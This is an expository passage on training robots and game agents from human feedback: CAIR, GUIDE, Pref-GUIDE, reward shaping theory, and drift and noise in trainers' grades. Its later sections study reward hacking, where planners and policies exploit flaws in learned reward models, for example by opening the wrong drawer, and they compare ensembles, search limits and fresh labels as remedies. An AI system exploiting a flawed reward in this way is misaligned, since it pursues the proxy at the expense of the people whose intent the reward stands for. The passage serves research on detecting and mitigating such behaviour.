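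Even when the slope of Ĥ is correct, following it takes the actor only to the nearest local maximum. If the trainer would accept a hard push in either direction, this actor can commit to one, which the broad Gaussian could not. But it may settle on the worse direction, because it never compares the values of Ĥ for the two.

### CAIR: one policy for the teacher and one for the task

Ĥ also leaves out the task's own reward. Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CAIR, short for Continuous Action-space Interactive Reinforcement learning, which trains two soft actor-critic networks side by side. One, Teach, learns from a teacher's +1 and −1, and the other, Env, learns from the environment reward. Each outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, and the agent draws its action from a mixture with

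μ = Δ · μ_teach + (1 − Δ) · μ_env, σ = σ_env

The weight Δ grows with the disagreement between the two policies, which CAIR measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action distributions. Because the formula gives both policies the same standard deviation, the divergence for one action dimension is (μ_teach − μ_env)²/(2σ_env²). The hyperbolic tangent maps the divergence to between 0 and 1, and a constant κ limits how much the agent may rely on the teacher.

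Suppose Teach proposes a force of 0.8 and Env proposes 0.2. If σ_env is 1, the divergence is 0.18, Δ is also about 0.18, and the mixed mean is 0.31. If σ_env is 0.5, the divergence is 0.72 and Δ would be 0.62, but κ = 0.5 caps it at 0.5, so the mean is 0.5. The teacher's weight therefore rises as σ_env shrinks, the opposite of what one would want late in training. The weight falls only if the two policies come to agree, so κ is the main limit on a poor teacher's influence.

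Averaging can also produce an action unlike either network's output. If Teach's output is a hard push left, Env's is an equally hard push right, and Δ is 0.5, the mean is zero and the car coasts. But because the networks are separate, setting Δ to zero immediately leaves only Env's policy in control, as it does when action biasing is used to choose from a list of actions.

Sheidlower and colleagues tested CAIR in two simulations, with programs as teachers. In a task where a robot had to push a ball to one of four goals, the program approved whenever the robot pushed the ball and disapproved otherwise. CAIR reached a 50% success rate in about 25 minutes, well ahead of the other reinforcement learning methods, including one with six learners running in parallel. It also overtook DQN-TAMER, which had to choose from a finite list of actions, even when a fully trained agent graded every DQN-TAMER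 step. The researchers attributed this to the list's limited precision.

On a two-legged walking task, CAIR led early, but some of the other algorithms later overtook it. Sheidlower and colleagues suspected that this happened because the simulated teacher approved almost everything once the robot could walk. A human teacher could have become stricter, but none took part in these experiments. CAIR also gives increasing weight to a teacher who disagrees with Env, which may have contributed.

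### GUIDE: a grade at every step

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) changed both how the trainer gives feedback and how the agent uses it. The trainer moves a mouse over a window beside the game, and the mouse's position sets a grade between −1 and 1, which the agent reads at every decision. In *Pref-GUIDE*, which reuses the recordings from *GUIDE*, ten consecutive grades span five seconds, so ten minutes yield about 1,200 grades, whereas a person pressing a key every two seconds would give 300.

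Many of the 1,200 grades are nearly identical because the mouse barely moves in half a second. The agent also cannot tell when the trainer has stopped giving feedback. If a trainer looks away with the mouse at 0.7, the agent keeps receiving 0.7, whereas TAMER would receive nothing and would not update its model.

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), 90 online participants judged a robot reaching for and pressing a button. They could be inconsistent both when grading on a continuous scale and when choosing between good and bad. The researchers still concluded that grades on a scale can improve learning if the agent handles them properly.

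Continuous grading makes credit assignment simpler. GUIDE shifts the whole stream of grades back by a fixed delay instead of spreading each signal over a window. The delay is two seconds in the bowling game and one second in the other two tasks, values the researchers chose by trying the tasks themselves. At two decisions per second, a trainer who reacts half a second faster or slower than assumed misplaces a grade by only one decision. The same error would misplace it by more than three decisions for the car in the valley, which acts every 0.15 seconds.

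GUIDE then adds the grade to the environment reward and trains an ordinary DDPG agent on the sum. Like c-Deep TAMER, DDPG updates its actor using the critic's gradient, so the methods differ mainly in what the critic learns to predict. In the table, h is the trainer's signal, r is the environment reward, and Q′ is the critic's estimate for the next state.

| Method | Critic's target |
|---|---|
| c-Deep TAMER | h |
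| DDPG | r + γQ′ |
| GUIDE | r + h + γQ′ |

GUIDE thus brings back bootstrapping and trains the agent to maximize accumulated approval, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone had found that designers who used human reward nearly always discounted it much more steeply. In GUIDE's two maze tasks, an episode lasts at most 15 seconds, or about 30 decisions, so even at the first decision, a grade given at the end of the episode counts for about three quarters of its full value.

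While the trainer grades the agent's behavior, another network, the feedback simulator Ĥ(s, a), learns by regression to predict the grades. The agent holds out one trajectory in five to detect overfitting. When the trainer leaves after ten minutes, the simulator supplies the grades, and DDPG continues learning from the same kind of summed reward.

### How added approval changes the best policy

GUIDE's sum is the simplest form of reward shaping, which performed worst of the methods that Knox and Stone compared. In theory, the policy with the highest total may not perform the task best.

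In one of GUIDE's tasks, an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step and gains 10 when it reaches a treasure. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and another takes 14. Ignoring discounting, the short route earns 0 and the long one −4. Now suppose the trainer likes to see the agent explore, and grades each step of the long route 0.5 and each step of the short one 0. When these grades are added to the task reward, the long route earns 14 · (−1 + 0.5) + 10 = 3 and the short one still earns 0, so a perfect learner would choose the long route.

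Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which added rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps that starts in s₀, these rewards add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀)

with the final F belonging to the last step and the final sₜ standing for the state in which the episode ends. All the potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the sum is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

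For example, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the treasure. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 1 for a step closer and loses 1 for a step back, so walking back and forth earns nothing. If a trainer instead gives 0.5 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, the agent gains 0.5 on every round trip. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards of this kind. They also showed that the added reward must take their potential-based form unless the designer knows more about the task, because any other added reward makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

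Trainers' grades do not have this form. They depend on the action and on the trainer's expectations, and trainers do not subtract exactly the right amount of praise when the agent retreats. Designers can try to restore the guarantee. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes potentials that also depend on the action, but the agent must then add Φ(s, a) back to its action values whenever it chooses an action. Another method, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) attributes to Behboudian and colleagues, reduces the added reward to zero by the end of training. GUIDE uses neither method, and its simulator keeps supplying the added reward after the trainer has left.

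In return, GUIDE can use a standard algorithm for continuous actions without modification. The trainer's feedback also gives the agent something to learn from before its first success. Until the agent finds the treasure, the environment reward is −1 for every action, so it gives no information about where to go, while a trainer can approve as soon as the agent turns into an unexplored corridor. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, and an agent with ten or twenty minutes of practice is usually far from that. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that whether shaping preserves the solution and whether it makes the task easier to learn are separate questions, and that theory is much less help with the second.

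The guarantee would also prevent a trainer from teaching the agent a preference that the environment reward omits, such as keeping away from walls, because added feedback could never change which policy is best.

In GUIDE's maze task, each step gives a reward of −1 and the trainer's grade adds at most 1, so no step before the treasure can earn more than zero. This happens to mean that finishing earns the agent more than wandering, as long as the trainer grades steps toward the treasure at least as highly as aimless ones.

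### Fifty trainers and three visual tasks

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks for GUIDE's main experiment, a sample they called the largest among related studies. Knox and Stone's 2014 experiments had more trainers, but their agents moved on a small grid, while GUIDE's learned from images and chose continuous actions.

In Bowling, the agent sets three numbers for each roll: the ball's starting position, the distance at which it begins to curve, and the direction of the curve. In Find Treasure, the agent explores a maze it can only partly see. It repeatedly chooses the two coordinates of its next destination, and a simple planner steers it there. Hide-and-Seek uses the same actions, but the target is a programmed opponent that runs away when the agent approaches.

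The GUIDE paper reports that each agent spent ten minutes with its trainer and then ten with the simulator, although *Pref-GUIDE* gives five minutes of feedback for Bowling. The researchers tested the maze agents on 100 new episodes every two minutes. They compared GUIDE with c-Deep TAMER and with DDPG and SAC agents that learned from the environment reward alone. CREW's study, also with 50 participants, had compared c-Deep TAMER with the same two algorithms.

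| Task | c-Deep TAMER against DDPG and SAC, in CREW's study | GUIDE against all three, in its own study |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | About 10 points higher with the 15 trainers who scored best on cognitive tests | Similar, with a slight lead over DDPG |
| Find Treasure | Faster learning | Higher success rate |
| Hide-and-Seek | About the same | Higher success rate |

On the two maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's and up to 50% higher than c-Deep TAMER's. Its lead over c-Deep TAMER was still as much as 40 percentage points when averaged over all 50 trainers. GUIDE also matched the other reinforcement learners in half the training time. GUIDE is built on DDPG, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of what ten minutes of grading adds.

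If the leads of 30% and 50% are both percentage points, c-Deep TAMER must have done worse than DDPG without a trainer on at least one maze task. That is hard to reconcile with CREW's results, where c-Deep TAMER learned faster than DDPG or did about as well. GUIDE's lead over c-Deep TAMER is also hard to interpret, because GUIDE had the environment reward, continuous grades, a fixed delay and a critic that accounts for future rewards, while c-Deep TAMER had none of these. The researchers did not test these features separately, so they did not show that moving a mouse is a better way to give feedback than pressing keys, or that accounting for future rewards is better than learning only from immediate feedback.

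Part of GUIDE's advantage evidently came from exploration. After two minutes of feedback, agents taught by the 15 trainers with the best test scores uncovered the maze faster than DDPG agents. The difference disappeared with more practice. This fits the idea that trainers helped mainly by guiding the agent before it had found the treasure often enough to learn from the environment reward.

The researchers also gave some agents a programmed reward for exploring and, once the target was in view, for approaching it. They regarded these agents' performance as an upper limit for GUIDE because the programmed reward had no noise or delay. Agents with the 15 highest-scoring trainers came closer to that limit than the average GUIDE agent did.

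### Who trains well

Before the training sessions, the participants took six short tests. They had to align a ball with a target by eye, react to a change of colour, predict a ball's motion, pick out a shape that was not a rotated copy of another, find a piece that fitted, and recognise a maze from a video. The researchers used the total score to select the 15 trainers.

Selecting trainers by a separate measure avoids the element of luck in Knox and Stone's comparison of their best and worst trainers. In GUIDE, people who scored higher on the tests tended to train better agents (p = 0.001). The published correlation coefficient, 7.522, is impossible because correlations must lie between −1 and 1. With 50 people, a p-value of 0.001 would normally correspond to a correlation of about 0.45, which would mean that the test scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the agents' performance.

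The mental rotation and fitting tests were the strongest predictors overall, and faster reactions were associated with better agents in Hide-and-Seek. CREW's study found the same pattern with c-Deep TAMER. Scores in Find Treasure were related to the rotation, fitting and motion tests, but no test significantly predicted results in Bowling.

A quick trainer's grades may match GUIDE's fixed delay better. Zhang and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for Hide-and-Seek, where the situation changes quickly. If so, measuring each trainer's delay beforehand could help slower trainers with little extra work. But people who do well on timed computer tests may also have played more video games or paid closer attention, and correlations cannot separate these explanations.

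## Drifting standards, model errors and training after the trainer leaves, 2024 to 2026

After GUIDE's trainer leaves, the agent depends on a network's predictions of the trainer's grades. Such predictions can be wrong because the grades were noisy, because the trainer's standard drifted, or because the actor has moved to actions that the network overrates. These failures need different remedies:

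- With noise, a trainer who means 0.5 gives 0.2 on one occasion and 0.8 on another. If the errors are independent and typically 0.3 in size, averaging 100 grades reduces them to 0.03.
- With drift, more grades don't help, because an average of early and late ones matches neither standard.
- When the actor exploits the model, every grade may be accurate. More grades for the old actions say little about the new ones.

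### How accurate grades can mislead an actor

Suppose that in one state the trainer's approval of a force a is H(a) = −(a − 0.3)², with a between −1 and 1. The agent has tried three forces and received an exact grade for each. It fits a straight line to these grades by least squares and gets a slope of 0.6.

| Force | Trainer's grade | Line's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
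| 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 (untried) | −0.49 | 0.48 |

The line is within 0.03 of every grade and ranks the three forces correctly. But an actor that follows the line's slope continues past 0.2 to full force, where the line predicts 0.48 and the trainer would give −0.49.

A trainer who is still present will give that grade, which becomes the fourth label and changes the slope to −0.28. The actor then moves to −1, where the line predicts 0.14 but the trainer gives −1.69. This fifth label changes the slope back to 0.6 and returns the actor to 1, where it stays. Each further label of −0.49 lowers the line and flattens it a little, but the slope never falls below 0.18, so the trainer can keep disapproving without changing the actor's action.

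A quadratic model fits the first three labels exactly and peaks at 0.3, but it is more sensitive to noise because the three forces are so close together. If each grade has a typical error of 0.03, the fitted curve bends upwards instead of downwards about one time in seven, and the actor again ends up at an extreme. If the graded forces were −1, 0 and 1, errors of that size would almost never make the curve bend upwards.

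If the trainer leaves after the first three grades, the agent with the straight line keeps pushing at full force permanently. Practice cannot reveal the mistake, because the agent's only feedback is the 0.48 that the line predicts. GUIDE's agents have some protection, since they still receive the environment reward. The trajectories that Zhang and colleagues held out to detect overfitting would not reveal such an error, because they came from the same sessions as the training data. Similarly, a fourth grade at a force of 0.1 would not reveal the line's error at full force.

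### How consistent trainers are

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests asking people about the same behaviour several times to measure how much their answers vary. It groups random variation and change over time under low precision. The timing of the repeats can help separate the two, because answers a minute apart should differ mainly through noise, while answers days apart can also reflect a new standard.

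Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used such repeats in *Moral Change or Noise?* to study moral choices, not agent training. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions also agreed less as the time between sessions grew, which noise alone would not explain. Some people came to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others seemed to vary at random. These changes took place over days, much longer than a trainer's session, which lasts minutes.

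In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen looked for inconsistency in the grades from GUIDE's 50 trainers. They used a pre-trained image network to turn each short piece of behaviour into a list of numbers, then plotted the pieces so that similar ones lay close together. In the two maze tasks, most trainers had given neighbouring pieces very different grades. The pattern was weaker in Bowling, where the view hardly changes. They also picked out pairs of nearly identical pieces, at least 100 time steps apart, that one trainer had graded clearly differently.

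Ji and Chen attribute this to rising standards, with trainers praising exploration at first and later expecting the agent to head for the target. The plots don't establish that, because random grading would produce the same pattern, as would a fixed delay that matched grades to the wrong moments. Each piece of behaviour is also only three frames long, and the trainer may have been reacting to what came before. Plotting the grades for one repeated behaviour over time would give better evidence of drift.

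A remedy for noisy labels can worsen the errors caused by a trainer's changing standards. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trained three reward models together, with each model selecting the comparisons it fit most easily to train another. With one to three expert demonstrations, its agents reached success rates of up to 90% on robot manipulation tasks even when 40% of the labels were noisy. If a trainer's standards have changed, however, the comparisons that are hardest to fit may be the most recent ones, and this filter would discard them.

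### Comparing each grade with its neighbours

When a trainer's standards drift, the action they consistently prefer can get the lower average grade. Suppose the trainer in the maze example always grades exploring 0.4 higher than turning back, but grades everything 0.6 lower late in the session. If the agent mostly turns back at first and mostly explores later, exploring can average a lower grade than turning back.

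| Behaviour | Early grades | Late grades | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 0.6, once | 0, nine times | 0.06 |
| Turning back | 0.2, nine times | −0.4, once | 0.14 |

An agent trained by regression on these grades learns to turn back. Ji and Chen therefore compare grades only within windows of ten consecutive grades, or five seconds, and assume the trainer's standard stays about the same for that long. Within each window, the program pairs every piece of behaviour with every other and records the one with the higher grade as preferred. If two grades differ by less than 5% of the feedback range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), it records a tie. It then fits a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the maze example, every comparison between the two behaviours would favour exploring.

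A new window starts at every grade, so 1,200 grades produce about 53,600 comparisons, but only about 10,800 of them are distinct. Two grades half a second apart usually appear together in nine windows, while two grades 4.5 seconds apart share only one. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs of grades close together in time, which are likely to differ least.

Short windows remove the effect of a change in the overall level of the grades, but they don't help if the trainer's ranking changes. If the trainer grades exploring above waiting early on but below it later, the model receives contradictory comparisons. Behaviour from the start of a session is also never compared with behaviour from the end, so their relative rewards depend on how the network generalises.

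Ji and Chen collected no new feedback. They took GUIDE's recordings and the agents saved when the trainers left, replaced the feedback network, and continued training for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze tasks. The comparison with GUIDE is unusually well controlled because both methods start from the same agents and grades. However, the results come from the same 50 people, so they are not an independent replication.

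| Task | One trainer's model, 15 trainers with the best test scores | One trainer's model, all 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Better than GUIDE | No loss to GUIDE reported |
| Find Treasure | Better than GUIDE | Slightly worse than GUIDE |
| Hide-and-Seek | Better than GUIDE | No loss to GUIDE reported |

The researchers published learning curves averaged over five runs but no table of scores, so the sizes of these differences are hard to state. For the 15 trainers, results were noticeably worse without either the windows or the ties.

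Ji and Chen attribute the loss on Find Treasure to noisy feedback, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. When two grades have independent errors, the typical error in their difference is 1.4 times that of one grade, while the true difference between moments a few seconds apart is often small. Local comparisons therefore protect against drift but are more sensitive to noise, a tradeoff that isn't worthwhile for every trainer.

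### Fifty trainers vote

To reduce the noise, a second version of the method uses all 50 trainers' models. The label for each pair of behaviours is the share of models that rate the first one higher, with a tie counting as half. If 35 models rate the first behaviour higher, ten rate the second higher and five rate them equally, the label is (35 + 2.5)/50 = 0.75. A final reward model learns from these labels.

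Agents trained with this model did better on all three tasks than those using GUIDE or a single trainer's model. They did about equally well whether they had started with one of the 15 selected trainers or with any of the 50. In both maze tasks, they also did better than agents trained with the programmed reward that had served as GUIDE's upper limit.

However, voting uses far more feedback than GUIDE. Fifty trainers spent ten minutes each on each maze task, over eight hours in total, while a GUIDE agent learns from one person. A fairer comparison is with a single reward model fitted to everyone's data. That model beat voting in Bowling and lost to it in the two maze tasks. Ji and Chen suggest that pooled data contains conflicting labels for similar behaviour. Bowling had shown the least inconsistency, so having more data may have been enough there.

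The 15 trainers with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group and cast between 29% and 30% of the winning votes, depending on the task, so their models agreed with the majority almost as often as anyone else's. If low scorers do train worse agents, different preferences may not be the reason.

### Searching harder against a learned reward

Neither short windows nor voting prevents an actor from finding actions that the reward model overrates. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this problem in simulated continuous control. Their agent is a planner, not a trained actor. At each step it takes the plan of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and creates 256 noisy variants, each 20 actions long. It scores the variants with a reward model learned from comparisons and carries out the first action of their weighted average. The researchers could strengthen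 the optimisation by giving more weight to the highest-scoring variants. The planner predicted movements with the true simulator, so a faulty physics model could not explain any failures.

On a drawer-opening task with a robot arm, the imitating policy earned 898 points. With a reward model trained on 500 simulated comparisons, gentle search earned 707 and hard search 504. With 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, who did not know the true scores, gentle search earned 851, while hard search earned only 216 and left the drawer shut in all 20 runs. Hard search with the true reward earned 1,090, so the search method was sound. On a window-opening task, harder search helped even with learned rewards.

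The reward model trained on the researcher's choices predicted 97% of held-out choices correctly, the best result in the study. As with the straight line, however, high accuracy on the labelled behaviour did not mean that a model could accurately score the planner's own variants. The model trained on 500 simulated comparisons was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for those variants had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true rewards.

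Much of the trouble with the human labels came from 55 pairs that the researcher could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. It did as well without 55 random pairs, but never succeeded without the 55 close ones. A planner that searches hard has to choose between plans that look almost equally good, and a tie does not teach the model which is better. Ties had nevertheless improved results on one walking task in B-Pref, and they help *Pref-GUIDE* ignore noise.

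In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in policies trained against a fixed reward model. They used Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores robot videos against a written instruction, to improve a policy for opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. They compared Robometer with the simulator's own signal for completing the task, using at most eight training runs per reward.

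| Change after training, in percentage points | Middle drawer opened | Only the wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate, but it also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%. Tracking only the success rate would have missed this problem. Most of the original policy's failures made little progress and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer scored almost as high as opening the right one. Training therefore replaced the low-scoring failures with attempts that opened either the right drawer or the wrong one.

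### Penalising disagreement

One remedy is to fit several models, called an ensemble, and penalize actions on which they disagree. In the straight-line example, if the agent draws three lines, each through two of the first three labels, they predict 0.71, 0.47 and 0.31 at a force of 1. The average is wrong by 0.99, but the standard deviation is only 0.16, because all three lines are straight and so err in the same way. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation from the average still chooses a force of 1. If it subtracts four, it chooses 0.27, close to the best force, and if it subtracts five, it chooses 0.13. A designer who didn't know the best force could hardly tell which penalty to use.

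The table gives average true returns for several of Bakshi and Bose's remedies under hard search. The runner is a simulated two-legged robot, and its reward models were trained on 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons.

| Method | Runner | Drawer, simulated labels | Drawer, human labels | Sliding a plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no search | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| One reward model | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
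| Five models, average minus one standard deviation | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Search limited by a calibration test | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| True reward | 980 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

The penalty recovered most of the loss on the drawer task with simulated labels but had little effect elsewhere. An ensemble requires computing time for five small networks but no extra labels. Because its members learn from the same labels, they tend to make the same mistakes. Their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

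*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) adds a second penalty for disagreement among three simulated annotators. This penalty covers a different kind of uncertainty, because more labels can reduce disagreement among models but may not reduce it among people.

Some methods reward disagreement between reward models instead of penalizing it. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), the agent receives a bonus where its reward models disagree, which encourages it to visit states whose rewards they predict poorly. The method also tests each model on newly collected preferences and resets those that perform badly. Such a bonus makes sense while a trainer can judge what the agent finds, but after the trainer leaves, it rewards the agent for going where the predictions are least reliable.

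### Limiting how far the agent moves

If the agent with the straight-line model is limited to forces between −0.2 and 0.2, the range it has tried, it chooses 0.2. The trainer would grade that −0.01, almost the best possible, even though the model is still wrong.

Bakshi and Bose proved how much such a limit can guarantee. Suppose the planner picks at random among the k highest-scoring of N variants, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of σ across all the variants. The true gain over an average variant is then at least

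predicted gain − σ · √(N/k − 1)

Suppose the scores of 256 variants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best variant typically scores 2.8 above average, but the formula subtracts 8, so in the worst case the true result is 5.2 below average. The best 64 variants score 1.27 above average, and the formula subtracts 0.87, so a gain of 0.4 is guaranteed. If σ is as large as the spread of the scores, no amount of search guarantees a gain.

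To estimate σ, Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own variants by true reward and counted how often the reward model ranked them the same way. They then used this estimate to limit how much the planner searched. This was the safest remedy they tested, and the arm completed both tasks in every run, but the imitating policy did better without any search in all four columns of the table. With human labels, the estimate justified no search at all. The limit did more to prevent severe failures than to improve behaviour, although it brought a small gain on a hopping robot.

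A deployed robot would need a person to rank the 100 pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the training data ranked them, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. It succeeded in all ten with the other researcher's rankings. People who check a model trained on their own judgements may not notice its mistakes if they would make the same ones.

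For a trained actor, the designer also has to decide what to limit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares limiting how much the policy's actions differ from a starting policy's with limiting which states and actions it visits, and how often. Small changes in each action can add up. An agent that moves 0.01 further to the right at every step ends up one unit further right after 100 steps. The table gives median true returns over five runs, where higher (less negative) is better.

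| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| No limit | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Limit on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| Limit on states and actions visited | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In insulin dosing, limiting the actions prevented the collapse but brought no improvement, while limiting where the policy went recovered most of the possible gain. The second limit requires the agent to train an additional network to tell its own states and actions from those of the starting policy. The results use the best strength found for each limit, which a designer could not identify this way without the true reward. The three tasks used hand-written faulty rewards, so the errors may differ from those of a learned Ĥ.

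Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation r with the faulty one under the starting policy. Suppose a new policy improves the faulty reward by 2 standard deviations and has moved a distance of 3, measured by the square root of the χ² divergence between the old and new visits. The guaranteed change in the true reward is

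r · 2 − √(1 − r²) · √(3² − 2²)

This is a gain of 0.26 standard deviations for r = 0.8 and a loss of 0.59 for r = 0.6. In their experiments, the method had better worst-case returns than the limit on visits in *Correlated Proxies*. The designer must still choose r, and a correlation measured on the starting policy's behaviour does not cover states that policy never visits.

Such limits also depend on the reward model being reliable on familiar behaviour. In the cabinet task, the original policy already opened only the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts, so staying close to it did not rule out the mistake. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed how quickly the mistake became more common.

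### New labels for new behaviour

A trainer can also judge what the agent does after it has started to exploit the model. Bakshi and Bose tested this on the drawer with the same total of 500 simulated labels. They used 250 to label recorded behaviour, trained a reward model, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 to label what the planner did. Hard search then earned 834 points instead of 504. With the ensemble penalty as well, it earned 975, which was more than the imitating policy earned and about as much as 2,000 labels for recorded behaviour alone had produced.

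New labels help only if the model can use them. The straight line could not, because lowering it at one end raised it at the other. Suppose instead that each new grade corrects the line only within 0.2 of the force the trainer judged. The actor then moves from 1 to about 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and, after the fourth grade, 0.2, which is within 0.1 of the best force.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds learned corrections to a reward function that a person has written. In each round, the agent optimises the current reward, and a trainer compares the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method then learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high and leaves the rest unchanged. This took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though the comparisons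 came from simulated trainers. Each round also requires more policy training, so a person has to wait or return several times.

When nobody can return to check the robot after training, some of the checking can be done beforehand. Luo and colleagues run the original policy once, have someone label the attempts that act on the wrong object, and compare the average score of those attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.61 on average and all attempts 0.32, so the test predicted that training would make the mistake more common. The test was correct in all nine of their studies, including one in which the robot stacked the wrong cube in 20% of attempts before training and 69% afterward. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, but the labeler has to know in advance which mistake to look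 for.

In simulation, the researchers could also correct the reward without labels. After each attempt, a program returned every object the instruction did not mention to its original place, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned almost no extra reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points during training, while successes rose by 14.1. The resulting policies also worked on the real robot, where they opened only the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.
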